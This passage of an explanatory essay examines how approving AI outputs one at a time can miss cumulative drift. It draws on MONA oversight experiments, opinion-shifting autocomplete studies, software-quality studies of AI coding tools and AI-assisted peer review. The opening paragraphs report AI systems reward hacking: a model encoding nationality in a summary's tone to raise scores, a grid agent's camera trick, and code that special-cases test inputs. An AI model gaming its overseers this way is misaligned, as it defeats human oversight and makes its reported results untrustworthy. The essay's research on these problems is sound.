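The overseer must judge a step's future value without seeing any of what actually follows. In one version of the loan test, approval of a summary depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model soon learned to signal nationality through the mood of the summary, because doing so led to better scores.

The predictions don't have to be very good, though. In the programming test, the approval ignored how much of the task the test cases covered, and MONA still worked. On the grid, the researchers added random errors to the approval, and MONA became less reliable as the errors grew. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored its performance without bringing back the trick with the camera, as long as it didn't plan too far.

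MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that checks for the expected test cases and prints the right answers, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. MONA also lowers performance, because the system won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. The researchers recommend against using it on the AI systems of early 2025, since the risks it addresses were still small.

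In the returns policy example, an overseer with enough foresight would notice that the first edit begins a series that will lead to a third of legitimate returns being refused. Nobody expects nearly that much foresight from a person approving a handbook edit. Reviewers are asked only about the edit in front of them, and a system trained on their honest answers could still produce all 40 edits.

The experiments show what can happen but give little idea of how often it does. Two of the three had only two steps and used a small language model. In the coding test, the researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

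### Better stories that resemble each other

Automated judges or formulas did the approving in these tests. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned people to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one story idea, or to have the option of asking for up to five. Writers could use the ideas or ignore them. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

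| Compared with stories written without AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for publication) | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to other stories in the group | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

The researchers measured similarity with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared each story with the average of the others in its group. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but scores for the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, and the increases were about a tenth of that span. The effect is modest, but it might be much stronger if writers took more than a three-sentence idea from the model.

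The raters judged the AI-assisted stories to be more novel, even though they were less varied as a set. Each rater read six stories and could compare them with stories in general, but had no way to notice that dozens of other stories used similar ideas from GPT-4. A publisher who bought the best-rated stories one at a time could improve every purchase and still end up with a less varied list.

Sameness can be useful, as it probably is when two customers of the furniture firm have the same complaint and get the same answer. It also doesn't imply a shift in any particular direction, and no writer in this experiment built on another's story, so the result is evidence of shared influence rather than drift. Other studies come closer to showing drift. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes one in which AI suggestions pulled writing toward Western norms, so that Indian authors described their own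 festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. It also describes a study in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were, which suggests that the supplier of a writing assistant can reduce the problem.

### Suggestions that move the reviewer's standard

Per-action review relies on a reviewer whose judgment is separate from the suggestions. Several experiments have found that the suggestions can change that judgment.

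In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an autocomplete assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

A study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found the same pattern across a larger set of topics. These included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants who saw the biased suggestions shifted toward the position the suggestions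 favoured, even if they used none of the suggested text. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards removed the effect. Most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter.

The results for people who rejected every suggestion matter most here. If someone rejects a draft and still moves a little toward its position, a record of rejections doesn't show that the reviewer's standard has stayed the same. At NASA, earlier approvals changed what engineers regarded as acceptable damage. The experimental results suggest that proposals may also shift reviewers' standards, even before anyone approves them.

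Committing to an answer before seeing an AI system's answer may not fully protect people from the system's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Over 300 trials, the participants became more biased.

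The effects may be larger or smaller among a firm's staff. The researchers deliberately biased these systems, and the participants were giving opinions or judging faces, not doing a job they knew well. An employee who has handled returns for ten years may have firmer standards. But few people care as much about the wording of a returns policy as about the death penalty, so their views on it may be easier to change.

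### Review sees the option, not the selection

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such shifts happen while people write. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session with an opinionated assistant, playing back a recording and asking what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so the three autocomplete studies are not fully independent evidence. The studies also share researchers, including the information scientist Mor Naaman, who worked on all three.

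The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers had paused to think of their next point, but began judging the assistant's point instead. They usually accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, or at least didn't disagree. One writer had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". After accepting suggestions, writers often added examples from their own lives, which made the assistant's points feel like their own.

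The writers felt in control and could reject or rewrite any suggestion, but they could judge only the ideas that the assistant showed them. If the assistant offers only criticisms of social media, someone who agrees with six criticisms and six points in its favour can end up with a critical post and still believe every sentence in it.

The logs fit this account. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it, about half of which they had typed themselves. Across all topics, writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it. For example, if one in five writers who saw no suggestion on a topic covered it, about one in two of those who saw one would.

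Part of this link may exist because what people wrote influenced the suggestions they saw. Autocomplete continues what the writer has just typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis isn't strictly causal. The differences between the groups are harder to explain this way, because the writers didn't choose whether they got the positive or the critical assistant, and each group's posts leaned toward its assistant's topics.

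#### The same approvals, a different policy

The mechanism doesn't depend on opinions or on autocomplete. Suppose that each week a competent reviewer would approve any of ten possible edits to the firm's returns policy. Five would raise total refunds by 1% and five would lower them by 1%. The AI system proposes one of the ten.

If the AI picks edits at random, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and after 40 weeks refunds will typically be about 6% above or below their January level. If it always picks an edit that lowers refunds, refunds will be a third lower. The reviewer correctly approves all 40 edits in both cases, so nobody can tell from the approval record which one happened.

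Checking a sample of cases would reveal the bias in the stingy compensation offers, but here each edit might be as good as it looks, and the bias is in which edits the system proposes. To detect it, someone has to ask what else the system could have proposed. Researchers could answer that question in the writing experiments because they had a control group of 462 people who wrote without an assistant.

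Stricter review only partly helps. It narrows the range of edits that can pass, and if every remaining edit changes refunds by less than 0.1%, 40 of them can't change the total much. But the system still selects which acceptable edits the reviewer sees.

The MONA experiments also showed a skewed selection among acceptable options. Many sets of test cases would have satisfied the automated judge, and ordinary reinforcement learning favoured those that made the next step easy. The skew can therefore come from training on later results as well as from an unintended habit. The reviewer of a pull request sees a working feature inside an already large function, and may not think of the version that put it in a separate function.

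People at work have some protection against this. They usually choose the task. An employee who asks for a "nearly sold out" banner, for example, decides what the AI system works on, though not how. Many also have their own ideas before they start. One of the 19 interviewees, a trained writer, typed quickly so that no suggestions could appear. But resisting took effort, and it didn't always lead writers back to their own topics. Another interviewee noticed that the assistant was too positive and argued against it, but still ended up writing about the topics it had raised.

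### From a single session to years of work

The agents in these experiments made at most eight rounds of changes to one program, and a typical essay took about four minutes. Results from such short tasks can't simply be multiplied to predict what happens at the furniture firm, which approves 40 suggestions a day for years. Average erosion among the agents was 0.68 and rose by 0.026 per checkpoint. At that rate it would reach 1, the highest possible value, after about 12 more checkpoints, so the rate would have to fall. Eight checkpoints are too few to show whether erosion would level out at 0.7 or at 0.95.

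Experiments leave out the ways organisations respond to trouble, which makes the harm look worse than it might be. For example, a team may spend a month restructuring a program that has become hard to change, or a manager may notice that complaints are rising. Experiments also leave out things that make correction harder, such as the departure of people who knew the design, or other systems coming to depend on a shortcut. It's hard to say which omission matters more.

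The quality of review may change too. One interviewee read suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then came to trust the assistant and, within a few minutes of starting, began accepting them without reading to the end. A single session can't show whether reviewers at work become careless in the same way or learn to read closely again after a few embarrassing mistakes.

Even a firm willing to run a long experiment would have only one observation of the combined outcome, because its 10,000 approvals produce one codebase and one returns policy. A convincing trial would need to randomly assign dozens of firms to different ways of working and follow them for several years, and the firms would probably replace their AI models many times before it ended.

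Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose replaying past software development, which can cover years of work in much less time. They plan to draw on 450 established projects and about 628,000 recorded issues, using only changes from before 2021 to avoid code that AI had already written. Agents will attempt the same fixes that developers once made, and the researchers will compare how quickly maintenance problems build up from release to release with the agents' fixes and with the developers'. They have published the plan but no results. The replay keeps the original list of requests, but in a working team, what people ask for next depends partly on the code they already have and on what they have noticed going wrong with it.

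## Measurements of software projects and firms that adopted AI tools

While Coppola and colleagues prepare their replay, other researchers have studied the records of teams that adopted AI tools. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the researchers must estimate what the same teams would have done without them. But these teams worked on their own projects for months or years, and the results include the effects of their usual reviewing.

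### What happened after 806 projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a whole codebase, change many files at once and run the tests. Developers can add a file of instructions for Cursor to a project. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of a project's first one as its adoption date.

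Programs usually grow whether or not anyone adopts an AI tool, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to Cursor growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 10,000 to 13,200 after adoption, while similar projects without Cursor go from 10,000 to 11,000. The adopter's score has grown by a factor of 1.32 and the others' by 1.10, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1.32/1.10 = 1.20, or a 20% increase.

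This works only if the adopter would have grown like the others without Cursor. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large feature, and the feature's complexity would then look like an effect of Cursor. To reduce this risk, the researchers matched each adopter to three projects in the same programming language with similar age and recent activity. Some adopters shared a match, which left 1,380 comparison projects. The researchers also ran the model on the months before adoption, when Cursor should have had no effect, and found no significant difference between the groups.

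| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Duplicated share of the code | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The warnings come from a tool that inspects code without running it and flags likely faults, security problems and parts that will be hard to maintain. Some warnings are false alarms. The complexity figure is an estimate of how hard the code is to follow, totaled over the whole program.

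The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as the model predicted they would have without Cursor, and made 55% more commits. In the second month the gain in commits fell to 14.5%, and from the third month neither measure was significantly higher than predicted. The extra warnings and complexity remained six months after adoption.

#### More code or worse code?

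Warnings and total complexity, like code smells, tend to rise with a program's size. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model of how size, warnings, complexity and speed affect one another from month to month. With size held constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The adopters' code seems to have been somewhat harder to follow than other code of similar size, but it drew about as many warnings.

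The 30% rise in warnings still matters, because somebody has to maintain the whole program. If reviewers apply last year's standard to every change but the team approves much more code, the program ends up with more warnings, and nobody has asked the reviewers how large it should be.

In the second model, the accumulated problems also appear to slow a project down. According to the paper, doubling complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, but its coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale implies a cut of about 39%. With that coefficient, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines a project adds by roughly 22%.

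But this slowdown is too small to explain why the early gains disappeared. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel Cursor's boost to speed. They think many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and stopped using it. The data give this some support, since speed stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor files.

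#### What the Cursor study can't separate

He and colleagues don't observe whether anyone reviewed a given change. The median project had three contributors, and a quarter of the projects had one or none on record, so some probably had no second person to review changes. The study therefore measures how programs changed after adoption under a mixture of careful review, careless review and no review, and can't show how much of the added complexity a competent reviewer would have let through.

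There is limited evidence that single changes usually look acceptable. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues of 567 pull requests written by the coding agent Claude Code, in which developers accepted and merged 83.8%. That study used a different tool, and the two sets of projects may have little in common. But a project can grow more complex even when developers accept most changes, which is why He and colleagues wanted to measure whole projects.

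Of the 806 Cursor adopters, 382 showed signs of using other AI coding tools, most often GitHub Copilot, and comparison projects could have used such tools without leaving a trace. The comparison is therefore not between AI and no AI. The averages may also understate the effects of heavy use, because effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who set up Cursor wrote at least 80% of the commits.

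The data end in August 2025, and current coding agents can do far more than Cursor could when these projects adopted it. The study is therefore less useful for estimating how much complexity the tools of late 2026 add than for showing that a tool can speed a project up briefly and leave lasting complexity behind.

It is less certain that AI tools increase code duplication. GitClear's well-known report on 2023 data warned of "downward pressure on code quality", and He and colleagues cite it when they object to simplistic accounts of AI and code quality. GitClear sells code analytics, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, and an industry-wide trend could have causes other than AI. The 7% rise in duplication among Cursor adopters could easily be chance, although heavy users may have had a modest real increase. The agents in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark did produce more redundant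 code as they went on.

Monthly totals also don't show whether warnings are being added faster or fixed more slowly. Suppose a project gains 100 warnings a month and each lasts three months before somebody fixes it, so about 300 are open at any time. If the total rises by 30% to 390, the project may be gaining 130 warnings a month because more flawed code is getting in, or each warning may be lasting 3.9 months because people are slower to fix it. To tell which, researchers would have to follow each warning from the commit that introduced it to the commit that removed it. That would also show how many of the faults introduced with AI survive later revisions.

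### Slower, fuller review at 655 firms

The projects in the Cursor study were mostly small and run by volunteers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover code changes, reviews, calendars and "issues", the entries a team makes in a tracking system for each task or fault. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all.

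The paper's November 2026 revision covers 720,542 developers (Software Architektur im Stream, *Produktivität mit KI*, 2026). Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the revision's results in detail. The estimates for firms that adopted AI agents changed noticeably between versions.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
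| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The newer estimate for resolved issues is above the upper limit in the August version. Better tools in the five added months may explain this, but the sample of firms also changed. Anyone who quotes a single figure for AI's effect on software output should probably include the month.

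Review at these firms became slower and more demanding. In the November version, the time from a pull request's submission to its approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. In the August version, reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

These figures suggest that reviewers weren't rubber-stamping the code. Woodruff, a software developer, had argued that most teams respond to a large increase in AI-written code by approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as the lines of code did. If the two estimates can be compared, the effort per line hardly changed.

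The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was slightly negative. This is good news for per-action review, because teams were producing much more code. One plausible explanation, which Woodruff favours, is that the additional pull requests contain more faults and reviewers catch them. That would also help explain why pull requests rose much more than finished work.

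Other explanations are possible. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version with 500 companies, suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or repairing old code, neither of which produces new features. Some faults also take months to appear, and bug reports cover only the faults that somebody notices and reports. As Woodruff points out, the paper has no data on outages, and companies that pay to have their engineering analysed may be more disciplined than most.

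The reviewers' knowledge may matter as much as their diligence. In 82.8% of reviews at these firms, the reviewer was already familiar with the code. How much useful review a firm can get therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the code, and it's not obvious that this number grows when an AI system writes more of it.

#### A vendor's figures that disagree

The company Faros AI reports much worse results in its March 2026 data from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams, which Osmani summarises in *Agentic Code Review*. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and a measure of defects per developer rose from 9% to 54%. Osmani finds it persuasive that organisations with competing commercial interests keep reporting lower quality.

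The data do conflict here, because defects per developer and bug reports per developer are meant to measure nearly the same thing. Chen and Stratton's comparison deserves more weight because it compares adopters with firms that went through the same months without adopting. Faros followed teams as their use of AI increased, and a team's products, deadlines and staff can change over the same months. Faros also found a rise in incidents, on which Chen and Stratton had no data. That rise is weak evidence, but a flat count of bug reports doesn't refute it.

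Some of the early trouble may also have passed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026 at customers of the testing company CircleCI. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions that everybody builds on, had recovered from a five-year low. Activity on unmerged branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams weren't delivering software any faster. CircleCI sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, as Faros does, although its data are more reassuring.

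### From commits to releases

A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. It compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who didn't. The cumulative effect on commits was an increase of 40% for autocomplete, 140% for agents that work interactively with a developer and 180% for agents that work on their own.

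Commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* explains this gap with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production needs the others. If AI triples the speed of writing code but people still test, review and release it at nearly the old pace, the slow stages limit total output.

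With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, there are about 2.15 times as many commits per release. A release that used to combine 100 commits would now combine 215, and the number of pairs that could interact would rise from 4,950 to about 23,000. These figures are only a rough illustration, because many commits belong to projects that never release anything, and developers may be splitting the same work into smaller commits. Still, a release is one of the few times a team ordinarily has a reason to look at the whole program, and releases seem to be getting rarer relative to the number of changes.

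Quartz (2026) notes that the study measures quality only indirectly and doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and that releases may take longer than commits to respond to AI adoption. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves. If AI takes over more of the testing and reviewing, the gap between commits and releases could close without anyone understanding more of the program.

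### Meta's growing changes

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published figures on the growing amount of code its reviewers face. Its engineers call a proposed change a "diff" and say that it "lands" when it joins the shared code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, while the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier.

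The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure in interviews and surveys.

Meta's response was RADAR, a system that reviews lower-risk diffs automatically and leaves the rest to people. For each diff, RADAR checks who or what wrote it, estimates the risk that it will cause an incident, has an AI model read the change, and runs automated checks. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and landed more than 331,000. Developers undid these diffs a third as often as other diffs, and their incident rate was a fiftieth as high.

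Those low rates mostly show that Meta can pick out safe changes. In an example from the paper, the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even before anyone reviewed either group. To find out whether automatic review is as good as human review, Meta would have to randomly assign similar diffs to each.

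RADAR also illustrates how individually safe changes could add up to a worse program. Its AI reviewer treats certain kinds of change as safe, including new log messages and defensive code, which guards against errors that may never happen. Adding one guard is nearly always harmless, but adding ten thousand, each correctly approved, could make it hard for developers to find the program's main logic. Adams and colleagues don't report that this has happened, but reverts and incidents wouldn't reveal it.

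Meta also uses AI to reduce complexity. One of its tools, RACER, lands about 3,000 diffs a week, and its tasks include deleting unused code and simplifying complicated functions. Lehman's law of increasing complexity made an exception for programs that somebody works to keep simple, and that work takes much less effort with AI. A firm that measures complexity and assigns agents to reduce it might avoid the result that He and colleagues found, but it would be relying on the complexity score to capture what makes a program hard to understand.

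### Do the studies contradict each other?

The studies' main findings mostly don't conflict. The furniture firm's shortcut to the stock table made its program harder to change, but every version worked, so no customer or employee had a fault to report. A team could see complexity rise by 40% and bug reports stay flat in the same year. Its reviewers could even contribute to this result if they concentrate on whether each change works. Some new review tools encourage that emphasis. *Spotlight*, the reviewing system in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), prioritizes correctness, security and performance over style and best practices, because people act on comments about the first three.

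The settings also differ. Compulsory review, automated tests and dedicated quality teams may help companies prevent problems that build up in volunteer projects, as He and colleagues suggest. Companies may also keep using a tool that volunteers would abandon, which would prolong both the gain in speed and any added complexity. Applying the same complexity measure to Chen and Stratton's firms would provide strong evidence about which effect is larger.

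If complexity slows development as much as He and colleagues estimate, firms that have used agents for a year or two should begin to lose some of their gains. But Chen and Stratton's estimates grew when they added data up to August 2026. Newer and better tools could be hiding a slowdown, or the firms' reviewers could have kept complexity down. A single average over all the months after adoption can't distinguish between these explanations.

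### Whether the software went where anyone intended

Suppose the furniture firm handles returns through a form on its website, and its 40 edits to the returns policy were changes to that form's code. Someone requested each change in an issue, and a reviewer checked each pull request. The form works as requested, so nobody files a bug report. In these studies' data, the firm would have 40 merged pull requests, 40 resolved issues, no incidents and perhaps a few dozen additional lines of code. The firm would appear to have had a productive year, even though a third of legitimate returns had stopped going through.

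Resolved issues come closest to recording what a team wanted, because somebody wrote each request down. But an issue covers only one request, and a team can fulfil every request and still dislike the combined result. Chen and Stratton also counted "epics", which group the issues of a whole project or feature, and in the August version found no significant change in the number of epics that firms completed. A completed epic shows that the team considers the work finished, but not whether the result matches what the team set out to build or what happened to the rest of the program during the work.

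To measure direction, researchers would need a dated statement of what people wanted, written before the changes began. The furniture firm, for example, could write in January that only the stock module should read the stock table, that the nightly count should take under 90 minutes, and that at least 90% of January's legitimate returns should still succeed. Researchers could then test every later version against that statement.

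The projects in the Cursor study may already contain something similar. Each has a file of instructions for the AI, and some of those files presumably describe how the developers want the program organised. GitHub keeps every earlier version of both the code and the file, so researchers could check whether the code still follows the first set of instructions a year later. They could also check whether developers had rewritten the instructions to match what the code had become, which would directly measure a moving baseline.

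To learn whether anyone had noticed a gap between the statement and the program, researchers would have to question the staff before telling them the results. They could ask which parts of the program read the stock table, or what share of returns the form now rejects. If most of the staff answered correctly, the firm had seen the change and tolerated it. If they were badly wrong about the program despite having approved every change to it, that would be aggregate illegibility, and the size of their errors would measure it.

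Careless review could produce the same wrong answers. To rule it out, researchers could ask experienced reviewers to spend an hour on each change in a random sample of those approved, and see whether they would still approve nearly all of them. The researchers would also need to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that had not, because the compiler Naur described lost its structure even though no AI was involved.

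## Measurements outside software: peer review and apartment rents

Some scientific conferences publish both the texts that people approved and the decisions that followed. Three or more reviewers score each submitted paper and write a report on it. A senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reports in a "meta-review" that recommends acceptance or rejection. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes all of this, even for rejected papers. Many reviewers now use AI to write their reports. Because the reports are public, anyone can check whether a single one is reasonable, then study thousands together to see what the AI has changed.

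### Estimating a share without judging any single review

Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable on single documents. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how much of a whole set of reviews came from AI, without labelling individual reviews.

A made-up example shows why estimating AI's share of many sentences is easier than identifying which ones it wrote. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of the sentences people write and 11% of the sentences AI writes. If it appears in 2% of a conference's sentences, AI must have written a tenth of them, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. With 100,000 sentences, chance would typically move that estimate by less than half a percentage point. But the word is weak evidence about any one sentence, because it is missing from 89% of the AI's sentences and people wrote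 45% of the sentences that contain it.

The real method uses many adjectives at once:

1. The researchers collected reviews from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people had written.
2. They gave an AI model papers and the conference's reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews too.
3. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each group. From these counts they could calculate the probability of any sentence x in human writing, P(x), and in AI writing, Q(x).
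4. For a new set of reviews, they found the AI share α that best explains the sentences, which is the value that maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all of them.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares from 0 to 25%. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share.

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
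|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% |

The estimates from before ChatGPT should be zero, so they roughly indicate the method's error. Reviews for 15 *Nature* journals showed no significant increase.

These figures are shares of text, not of reviews, and they don't show who made the judgements. Having ChatGPT correct the grammar of a human review barely raised the estimate, but having it expand a reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs raised it about as much as having it write the text from scratch. A reviewer who made every judgement and had ChatGPT write them up would therefore count as a heavy user.

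In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) has since applied the method outside science, to consumer complaints, press releases and job postings.

### Patterns across thousands of reviews

Liang and colleagues also compared groups of reviews and found that AI text was more common in those submitted within three days of the deadline and in those whose writers reported low confidence. Reviewers who replied less to the papers' authors also seem to have used it more.

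These patterns suggest that some reviewers were short of time or knowledge, so part of the problem may be careless review.

Another finding is closer to aggregate illegibility. For each paper, the researchers identified the review closest in meaning to the average of that paper's reviews and the one furthest from it. The closest reviews contained more AI text than the furthest ones. An author who receives three fair but nearly identical reports loses much of the benefit of having three readers, and no one could detect that loss by reading a single report. The finding resembles the result for the stories written with GPT-4's ideas, but in that study the researchers assigned the AI at random. In the peer review study, people who write conventional reviews may simply be more likely to use ChatGPT.

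### A small tilt in the scores

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied whether AI assistance affected decisions at ICLR 2024. They used a commercial detector to label individual reviews, then corrected the total using the detector's false positives on reviews written before ChatGPT. They estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews had AI assistance. This is compatible with the 10.6% in the table, because an assisted review may contain only some AI sentences.

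AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper 0.14 points higher than human reviews did, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores vary much more than that for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the ICLR data in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026). The systematic difference is therefore about 0.08 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the one in the furniture firm's compensation offers.

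To measure how AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues paired papers on similar topics. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores matched. The remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

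The conference accepted about 2,260 papers. Exactly one AI-assisted review was given to 2,619 submissions, so the average effect implies about 80 extra acceptances. If the number of places was roughly fixed, about as many other papers were rejected that would otherwise have been accepted.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Those who chose to use AI may already have been more generous. Still, the calculation shows how a bias that is trivial in any one review can change dozens of decisions overall.

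### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more specific bias in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. They applied the method of Liang and colleagues to individual texts and counted a text as AI-assisted if its estimated AI share was above 15%. Some of those labels must be wrong, since the method works best on large sets of texts. Random mislabelling would make the AI-assisted texts and the others look more alike than they are.

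| How far AI-involved reviews scored above human reviews (ICLR, points) | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reviews, allowing for research area | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| AI-assisted reviews, compared on the same paper | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o | 1.62 | 2.25 |

Most of the gap that looks like favouritism in the first row disappears in the second, where both reviews are of the same paper. The remaining 0.10 points could be chance (p = 0.058).

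The main explanation is paper quality. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more lenient toward weak papers and hardly more lenient toward good ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

Leniency toward weak papers can look like favouritism toward AI-assisted papers, even if reviews ignore how a paper was written. Suppose AI assistance in reviewing adds half a point to every weak paper's score and nothing to a strong one's. If 20% of human-written papers and 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonus is 0.1 points for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

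Some favouritism may still exist. One analysis found extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The stricter comparison on the same paper didn't confirm this, but it included fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers in each of the two middle groups.

The third row of the table suggests what the human reviewers contributed. When the researchers had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, however good they were. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini similarly inflated weak papers' scores. Real AI-assisted reviews of human-written papers were only 0.24 points more generous than human ones, compared with 1.62 for GPT-4o alone. Either people corrected most of the AI's leniency, or they made their own judgements and used the AI for the writing. Both would be good news for per-action review, although the AI-assisted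 reviews were still slightly more generous.

Area chairs may also have discounted some of these scores. AI-assisted reviews matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews.

### Meta-reviews and a study that found no effect

By ICLR 2025, up to 49% of meta-reviews showed signs of substantial AI use. Among papers with similar scores in the same research area, those with an AI-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. Sharma and colleagues' confidence interval is too narrow for a sample of about 19,000 papers, so the size of this effect is less certain than the interval suggests.

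Area chairs also don't appear to have been copying the AI's verdict. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a decision, it accepted 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%. If chairs had followed advice like that, AI-assisted meta-reviews would have been harsher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI for acceptances, where they mostly have to summarise praise, and write rejections themselves. In that case the decision led to the AI use, not the reverse. More lenient chairs may also be more likely to use AI.

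*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI use does not significantly affect scores, but it uses a different comparison from the other two studies. Within AI-assisted reviews, Wu and colleagues counted how often reviewers mentioned topics such as originality or clarity, and checked whether those counts went with higher or lower scores. The correlations were tiny, between −0.05 and 0.06, but they would have been the same if AI assistance had added a point to every score, so the result doesn't contradict the other two studies. Wu and colleagues also accept that AI-assisted reviews tend to score higher.

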